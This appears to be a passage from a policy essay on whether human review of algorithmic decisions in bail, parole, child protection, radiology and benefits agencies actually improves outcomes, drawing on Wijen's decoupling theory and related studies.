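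An agency that finds its reviewers improving results should also ask whether they do so mainly by rejecting more proposals. If so, it could get the same benefit more cheaply by setting the system to propose fewer stoppages. Whether the judge in the study did better also depends on one's values. The judge was clearly preferable only for someone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For new violent crime, the figure was 0.35. The trial also covered only one judge, who might have been among the best 10 percent in the other city.

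### Parole officers and child protection workers

Parole officers in Georgia receive a score from 1 to 10 for each person released from prison, with a recommendation for standard, high or specialised supervision. Officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 cases close to the cut-offs between levels. Officers followed the recommendation in 6,157, chose stricter supervision in 1,254 and looser supervision in 941. Within three years, 55 percent of the people supervised more strictly than recommended were arrested again, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the recommendation.

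Officers may have picked people who were less likely to be arrested anyway, so the raw figures are weak evidence. The study therefore relies on people having been assigned to officers by chance, and on some officers overriding more than others. It concludes that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and looser ones had no significant effect. The second finding is weak because, with 941 cases, even a simple comparison of the groups would miss a rise of three percentage points more often than not.

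The first finding is open to the same doubt as the Wisconsin trial. If closer supervision reduces arrests for nearly anybody, the officers could have got this result by choosing people at random, and the state could get it without them by lowering the cut-offs. Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers notice things the algorithm leaves out, but to show that the officers' judgement added something, the study would need to compare them with an algorithm that put the same number of people under strict supervision.

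The strongest evidence that people can add something comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided each morning which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would enter foster care. The score was based on the family's past records and did not use the new report.

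Children whose cases came with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated no more families than before, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose better which families to investigate. Children in the families they left alone came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often in the families they visited. Meeting notes suggest that the score moved the discussion towards what had changed in the family, which the algorithm couldn't take into account. Nearly all of the benefit was in complicated cases.

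This trial also measured an outcome in the full sense, because the agency exists to reduce injuries to children. But it randomised access to the score, so the 21 percent is the effect of giving workers the algorithm's score. To estimate what the workers added to the algorithm, Grimon and Mills considered a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. They favoured this rule by assuming that children whom the workers visited, but whom the rule would have skipped, would have been no worse off without a visit.

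The workers with the score did better than this imaginary rule, but the difference in harm was too small to distinguish from chance. The harm estimates therefore don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that people and algorithm together would outperform automation in both efficiency and fairness. The evidence on fairness is somewhat stronger. The rule alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that this would have protected their children better. The rule was also a weak comparison, because the agency had deliberately kept the current allegation out of the algorithm so that the workers would supply it.

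A software fault at a child maltreatment hotline showed staff some wrong risk scores, which allowed a more direct test of whether people catch errors. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) used the fault to test whether staff were more likely to override scores that were wrong. This is similar to planting errors, except that the fault was accidental and the cases were real. Staff decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the hotline introduced the tool, so the wrong scores tested whether staff were following it blindly. The Allegheny County study that Green cites as an exception, in which staff overrode many errors, suggests that people who have the caller's account as well as the score do not necessarily follow the algorithm blindly.

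### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Most of the laboratory evidence that reviewers defer to a system comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

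| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People usually quote these figures to show automation bias. They can also give a rough answer to the question about outcomes. Review improves results when the errors that reviewers correct outnumber the correct outputs that they spoil. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its errors and spoil a share f of its correct outputs, that means

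e × c > (1 − e) × f

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 percent of the wrong suggestions and spoiled 17.7 percent of the right ones. At the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, they would have corrected about 14 of every 100 suggestions and spoiled about 12, a gain of one or two. The inexperienced ones would have corrected 6 and spoiled 14. By this arithmetic, even the very experienced radiologists, the best group, would improve on the system only if the system were wrong more than 28 percent of the time. At an error rate of 5 percent, they would correct about 2 in 100 and spoil about 17.

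This calculation is probably too harsh on the radiologists. It counts a reader who picks the neighbouring category as wrong, even if the patient would get the same care. People may also behave differently with a system that is rarely wrong. But the calculation supports the earlier point that rare errors are hard to correct without making sound results wrong. Agency B's staff caught only 15 percent of errors, but they still made a net gain because they made fewer than 1 percent of the sound proposals wrong.

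The fall from about 80 percent to 20 also overstates the damage that wrong suggestions do, because correct suggestions presumably helped the readers reach 80. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to supposed advice rather than how they work with a real product.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, handles this better because its nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings, compared with 18 without the AI, and very experienced readers did so in 19 both with and without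 it. Each group had only three readers, but the result suggests that enough expertise can protect people from a false alarm, while the mammography study suggests that it protects them only partly.

A false reassurance may be harder to resist. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which radiologists typically found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. This makes the two kinds of decoupling harder to tell apart. If a rule requires the reader to examine the image, she follows it less fully when the system wrongly indicates that there is no cancer, and the weaker review then leaves the system's error uncorrected. An investigator who measures only the outcome would see the missed cancers and might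 conclude that careful reading doesn't work.

### How closely the studies resemble required review

According to Green, Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". Under a rule like that, or the benefits agency's, the system proposes a decision, a person examines it, and the case goes ahead unless she objects. None of the studies tests exactly this arrangement.

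| Study | What the system provided | Who decided | Comparison with the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | A recommendation to release or detain | Judges, in real cases | Estimated, at the same release rate |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Risk scores and a recommendation on bail | One judge, in real cases | A range of possible values |
| Grimon and Mills | A score, which workers could ignore | Teams, in real cases | Estimated, under favourable assumptions |
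| Assamidanov and Powell | A recommended level of supervision | Parole officers, in real cases | Only the effect of overrides on arrests |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A simulated suggestion | Radiologists, on test images | None, but a rough one is possible |

The bail judges are the closest comparison, since they received a definite recommendation and had the power to reject it. But bail was their decision before there was an algorithm. They saw the defendant's case for themselves and had to decide something even if they ignored the score. A reviewer with 40 proposals a day, most of them right, is in a weaker position. She sees each case as the system presents it, and she can confirm a proposal with one click but has to explain any objection. For those reasons alone, it would be surprising if reviewers like her did better than the judges.

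The reviewer, however, can check facts, whereas judges can only predict. In the child protection trial, too, people seem to have helped most by using facts that the algorithm didn't have. Judges' poor record at prediction is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who can make enquiries, but fairly good evidence about reviewers who can only look at the system's screen.

Most of the studies also measure people at one stage of using a system, but reviewers may come to trust it more with each case or learn where it goes wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly. An agency can notice a trend without an elaborate design by re-deciding a batch of overturned and accepted cases every few months and checking whether the net gain is shrinking.

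If the law entitles every claimant to a review, an agency can't run a trial that leaves a random half of them without one. Grimon and Mills faced the same obstacle, which is why their algorithm-only rule was never put into practice. But an agency can still compare two ways of reviewing, since everyone then gets a review. Agency B could give one group of cases the usual few minutes and another group 20 minutes with a telephone call. If the longer review cut wrong results from 7.6 percent to 4 percent, about 660 cases in each group would be enough to detect the change. The longer reviews would take 220 hours. Establishing the right answers afterwards would take at least another 440 hours, because it covers all 1,320 or so cases and can hardly be quicker per case than the longer review. If wrong results stayed near 7.6 percent with the longer review, the agency would know that lack of time wasn't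 its reviewers' main problem.

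## Whether closing one gap widens the other

When an agency finds that its reviewers aren't reading the files, it will probably make rules about how to read them. Reviewers may then open every file but judge the cases no better, or even worse. In a 2014 article on sustainability standards, Wijen made the general argument that in opaque fields, where outsiders have trouble seeing what people do and what results, the measures that get organisations to follow a policy also make the policy less likely to achieve its goal.

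### Why strict rules can defeat their purpose

Wijen begins with why a farm or factory might adopt a standard and not follow it. Its managers may not have noticed that a practice matters, may not know how to change it, or may prefer to save money because nobody is watching. Standard setters try to solve each problem. They write specific rules to direct managers' attention. Fairtrade's rules for hired labour, for example, cover child labour, forced labour, collective bargaining and safety, where a vaguer standard might only ask growers to promote social equity. To motivate managers, standard setters offer benefits such as a higher price, and withdraw them from anyone caught breaking the rules. To give managers the knowledge they need, they teach everybody the same "best practices", which are also easier to inspect than methods each farm has worked out for itself.

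These measures secure compliance best when they are the same everywhere and leave little to interpretation, but Wijen thinks the same features make them harmful. In an opaque field, problems have many connected causes, so a rule about one of them can make another worse. Some small farmers said that enforcing the ban on child labour could reduce a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school. Conditions also differ between places, so a ban that a middle-income producer can afford may hurt a poor one. Finally, a farmer who knows a better way to reach the goal can't use it if inspectors accept only the approved method.

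An organisation can have both gaps at once, or neither, but the remedies for them conflict. A strict standard risks missing its goal, but if the standard is flexible, some organisations will adopt it for show. Wijen concludes that no standard in a highly opaque field can fully achieve its goals. He expects much less conflict between the remedies in transparent fields.

This is a theoretical argument, and its examples show only that uniform rules can misfire. The farmers' remarks come from an investigation by African journalists with "rip-off" in its title, not from a neutral survey. Nestlé's experience is slightly stronger evidence. According to *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, the company made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour on cocoa farms, but many years later these efforts had not substantially reduced it. But the monitoring may have been too weak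 for the problem without making anything worse.

### Wijen's three remedies

Wijen thinks rule-makers can reduce the conflict but not remove it. For example, they can work out a rule's side effects before imposing it, by mapping what else it affects and running simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, this might lead them to limit children's working hours and require employers to provide schooling, rather than ban child labour completely.

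Another is to get the people who follow the rules to care about the goal. Rule-makers can choose applicants who share it, train them in the reasons for the rules, and bring them together to compare experiences, as happens in the farmers' clubs under some standards. People who share the goal need fewer detailed rules, so they can have more freedom. Wijen doesn't expect this to convert anyone who joined purely for the money.

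His last remedy is to keep a few principles that apply to everyone and add separate rules for different circumstances. Small fisheries in developing countries, for instance, have little data about their catch, so they need a different standard from large cooperatives that have plenty. Too many separate rules would bring back the confusion that uniform rules were meant to end, so he recommends them only where conditions really differ.

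### Four rules that make review visible

Wijen wrote about farms and fisheries, so applying his argument to human review is an inference, as are the effects described below. An agency might well adopt the rules themselves after an embarrassing audit.

Setting a minimum time per file lets an agency check whether each file was open long enough for someone to read it, but it can also take time away from the cases that need it most. Suppose a reviewer has 150 hours a month for 1,000 files, and 900 of them are simple and need four minutes each. That leaves 54 minutes for each of the 100 difficult ones. If the agency sets a minimum of eight minutes, the simple files take up 120 hours, and she has only 18 minutes for each difficult one. Or she may leave simple files open on her screen while she works on something else, which makes the log overstate how long she spent reviewing them.

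Compulsory written reasons show what the reviewer considered, and writing them may make her think harder. But if she has to give reasons only when she rejects a proposal, each rejection takes an extra quarter of an hour, nearly as long as four simple files. She may also come to prefer reasons that are easy to defend in writing, such as a payslip in the wrong name, over a suspicion, formed during a telephone call, that the records have confused two people. The Polish advisers whose trainer warned them against correcting profiles faced a similar burden. Requiring reasons for confirmations too would remove the imbalance, but it would take more time and encourage staff to paste in stock phrases.

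Sign-off fields, where the reviewer ticks each thing she has checked, show who checked what and when. They work well as reminders of each step, but she may stop looking once every box is ticked. Suppose she has to confirm that the name, amount and date in the income record match the proposal. If the income belongs to a relative with the same name, they all match. She can then fill in the form truthfully and confirm a wrongful stoppage, because no box covers whose income it is.

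An override target is the only one of the four rules that shows whether review changes anything, but it can also do the most damage. In the example of agency C, 200 of 10,000 proposals were wrong and staff caught them all. If managers demanded an override rate of 5 percent, staff would have to overturn 500 proposals, including 300 that were right. The agency would then have 300 wrong results, compared with 200 if nobody had reviewed anything.

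Wijen's remedies suggest gentler versions of these rules. The agency could work out how reviewers will find the time before it sets a minimum. It could let them discuss difficult cases and tell them how appeals turned out, so that they care more about wrongful stoppages than about the form. And it could require a few things in every case, such as the power to reject and a look at the claimant's evidence before the payment stops, but vary the other checks, with a quick check for mismatched dates and a telephone call for undeclared income.

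A benefits agency can also check whether individual decisions were right, which a fair-trade label mostly can't do. If planted errors and re-decided cases show that a reviewer judges well, her managers don't need to prescribe how long she spends on each file. A court that reviews predictions about reoffending can't measure results as easily, so it has more reason to rely on rules about conduct, and the trade-off should be more serious there.

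### Evidence from companies and charities

Ramoglou and colleagues describe a development charity whose Asia office focused on the number of beneficiaries at the expense of its mission. The case supports Wijen's view that people concentrate on what a measure makes visible. It is weaker evidence about enforcement because, if the UK director's account is right, a number can distort people's judgement even when nobody punishes them for missing a target.

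*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* examines the opposite case, companies whose policies did achieve their goals. It compares four multinationals under invented names: SouthMining, NorthMining, the water company WaterCo and the tobacco company TobaCo. The researchers held 81 interviews with managers and collected 70 reports, news articles and web pages. They picked out 13 social and environmental projects that the companies had definitely carried out, and judged each by whether the managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had worked. In three cases the managers were satisfied and the beneficiaries weren't, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

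| Company | Projects judged to have achieved their goal | How it ran them |
|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | 3 of 4 | Local managers learned and adapted |
| WaterCo | 2 of 3 | Local managers learned and adapted |
| NorthMining | 1 of 3 | Head office set common standards |
| TobaCo | 0 of 3 | Head office set common standards |

The researchers call the first approach experimental. Local managers found out about local conditions, changed the work accordingly, and learned more from the change. One success was SouthMining's HIV programme, which it developed in consultation with the community. Within three years, most of its HIV-positive employees had registered and nearly half of those had started treatment. In the other approach, head office collected information mainly to report on it, and sent standards down for everyone to follow. NorthMining formed a partnership with local authorities that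 was supposed to bring money to people near one of its mines. The authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died.

All four companies described similar outside pressure and mentioned regulation most often, so pressure alone doesn't explain the difference. Managers at the two more successful companies were also more likely to say that social responsibility increases profits, while those at the other two talked about reducing risk. An organisation that adopts a rule mainly for protection has a reason to want it applied identically everywhere, because uniform application is easier to defend.

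There are several reasons for caution about this result. The researchers developed their explanation from the same projects it explains and haven't tested it on other companies. If the 13 projects were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as five of seven against one of six about one time in ten. Wherever there was enough information, the successful projects involved local learning or adaptation and the failures involved neither, but the same people judged both whether the projects succeeded and whether the explanation fit. The beneficiaries' opinions sometimes came from campaign groups or from the managers themselves.

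The study included only projects that companies had carried out, so it can't show whether flexibility leads other organisations to do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate, and that consistency may help prevent a company's worst effects. A uniform minimum with room for judgement above it would fit both observations.

Two other studies they cite had differing results. Dick and Coule found that charities were more likely to achieve their goals when they could justify departing from accepted but dysfunctional methods, which supports Wijen. But Olsen and colleagues found that companies with better and more mature policies were less likely to show means-ends decoupling. A formal policy isn't necessarily a bad one, and an agency that has refined its review procedure over ten years may have removed many of the faults that hurried rules would contain.

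### The governance inversion hypothesis

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the stronger claim that as regulation grows, organisations may add committees, policies and audits while losing actual control over their AI systems. Authority spreads across departments, some of the new bodies can only advise, outside suppliers control the technology, and decisions slow down because so many people have to agree.

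In the benefits agency, a reviewer who spots a faulty rule in the software might have to persuade the legal team, the data team and the supplier before anyone corrects it. Each of them may be involved for a good reason, but the system could stop several hundred more payments before the rule is corrected.

Wijen describes people who follow a rule so rigidly that it stops serving its purpose, whereas Frimpong describes people who lose the power to act. A reviewer without that power isn't complying with a rule that requires it, so the new layers of governance would produce policy-practice decoupling, the gap they were meant to close.

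Frimpong offers no data of his own. He sets out six propositions for others to test and calls them exploratory, although in places he refers to "findings". The closest evidence he cites is an earlier study he wrote with Botchey, which found that many roles in AI governance are advisory and poorly resourced, but it doesn't show that regulation weakened them. Buying complicated systems from outside suppliers may both attract more regulation and leave organisations with less control. To test whether regulation itself reduces control, researchers could record who can stop or change a system, and how long it takes them, before and after a new law applies, and compare organisations the law covers with similar ones it doesn't. Until someone does this, the idea is a reason to check who can act, but not a reason to regulate less, which Frimpong doesn't propose.

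### Promises that practice may catch up with

Haack and Schoeneborn object that the trade-off is static, because it assumes that an organisation that adopts a policy for show will keep it that way unless forced to change. But companies accused of neglecting their policies often respond by promising in public to do better, and critics can then hold them to the promise. Haack and Schoeneborn call such companies "morally entrapped". Over time, talking with critics may change what the managers want as well as what they do. On this view, an empty policy can become a real one without strict enforcement.

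Suppose the benefits agency announces that a person examines every case before a payment stops, although it has too few staff to do this. A claimants' group quotes the announcement whenever a payment stops by mistake, and a newspaper asks how many reviewers there are. After a year, the agency hires some. If the legislature had instead required eight minutes of review and a form for each case from the start, the agency might have complied and done nothing more.

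In his reply, Wijen agrees that adoption for show can become more substantial, and points out that he had already said so in his article. He denies that it will reliably become fully substantial, because a firm that wants access to a market will still want it at low cost, even after years of meetings.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and earlier studies include cases that support each. One of the banks studied by Crilly and colleagues seemed to be gradually bringing its practice into line with its policy, while the youth centre's planning faded. Promises probably work best when outsiders can tell whether an organisation has kept them, and a newspaper can count reviewers much more easily than the wrongful stoppages they miss. So a public promise may well bring practice closer to the rule, but it will do less for the rule's purpose unless the agency also promises to publish results,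 such as how many planted errors its staff catch.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table shows what the argument implies for the benefits agency. The first three findings are usually policy-practice decoupling. The last three are means-ends decoupling if the rule only requires staff to read the file and decide. The pairings are mostly inferences, since nobody has tested them against one another.

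| What the investigator finds | What is likely to help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Too many files for the hours available | Fewer files or more staff | A minimum time that staff can't meet |
| Managers don't want review to change anything | Published records and penalties | Training the reviewers |
| Staff don't understand what the rule asks | Clear instructions and practice on real cases | Penalties |
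| Staff read the files, but the files lack the decisive facts | Claimants' letters on screen, telephone calls | Training in how to read files |
| Staff have the facts but defer to the system | A judgement recorded before they see the proposal | More minutes with the same screen |
| The system is rarely wrong, and staff spoil more results than they correct | Review of doubtful cases only, or a different safeguard | An override target |

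Training, a fairly cheap remedy that nobody objects to, can make results worse when files lack the facts reviewers need. In the example of agency B, 800 of 10,000 proposals were wrong, and staff caught 120 of them and overturned 80 sound ones. Suppose 640 of the wrong proposals look correct because the fact that would expose them isn't in the file. Perfect training would then let staff catch at most 40 more errors. But it may also make them more suspicious. If they overturned another 1% of the 9,200 sound proposals, they would add 92 mistakes. The agency would then have 812 wrong results, up from 760 before the training and more than the 800 it would have with no review. Managers might also conclude that their reviewers were hopeless, when the reviewers had lacked the information they needed.

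The opposite mistake is to improve the file when nobody opens it. An agency could spend a year adding claimants' letters to reviewers' screens, and staff could still release the day's proposals in one batch.

If both gaps are present, a small trial is safer than starting by enforcing the rule across the whole agency. Staff have to do a check before anyone can tell whether it works, but agency-wide enforcement is expensive and may make a badly designed rule harder to change. A trial also resembles Green's proposal that agencies justify review before relying on it. The 660 longer reviews in the trial described earlier would take one reviewer about six weeks. Once other staff had established the right answers, the agency would know whether 20-minute reviews help before it imposed them on everyone else.
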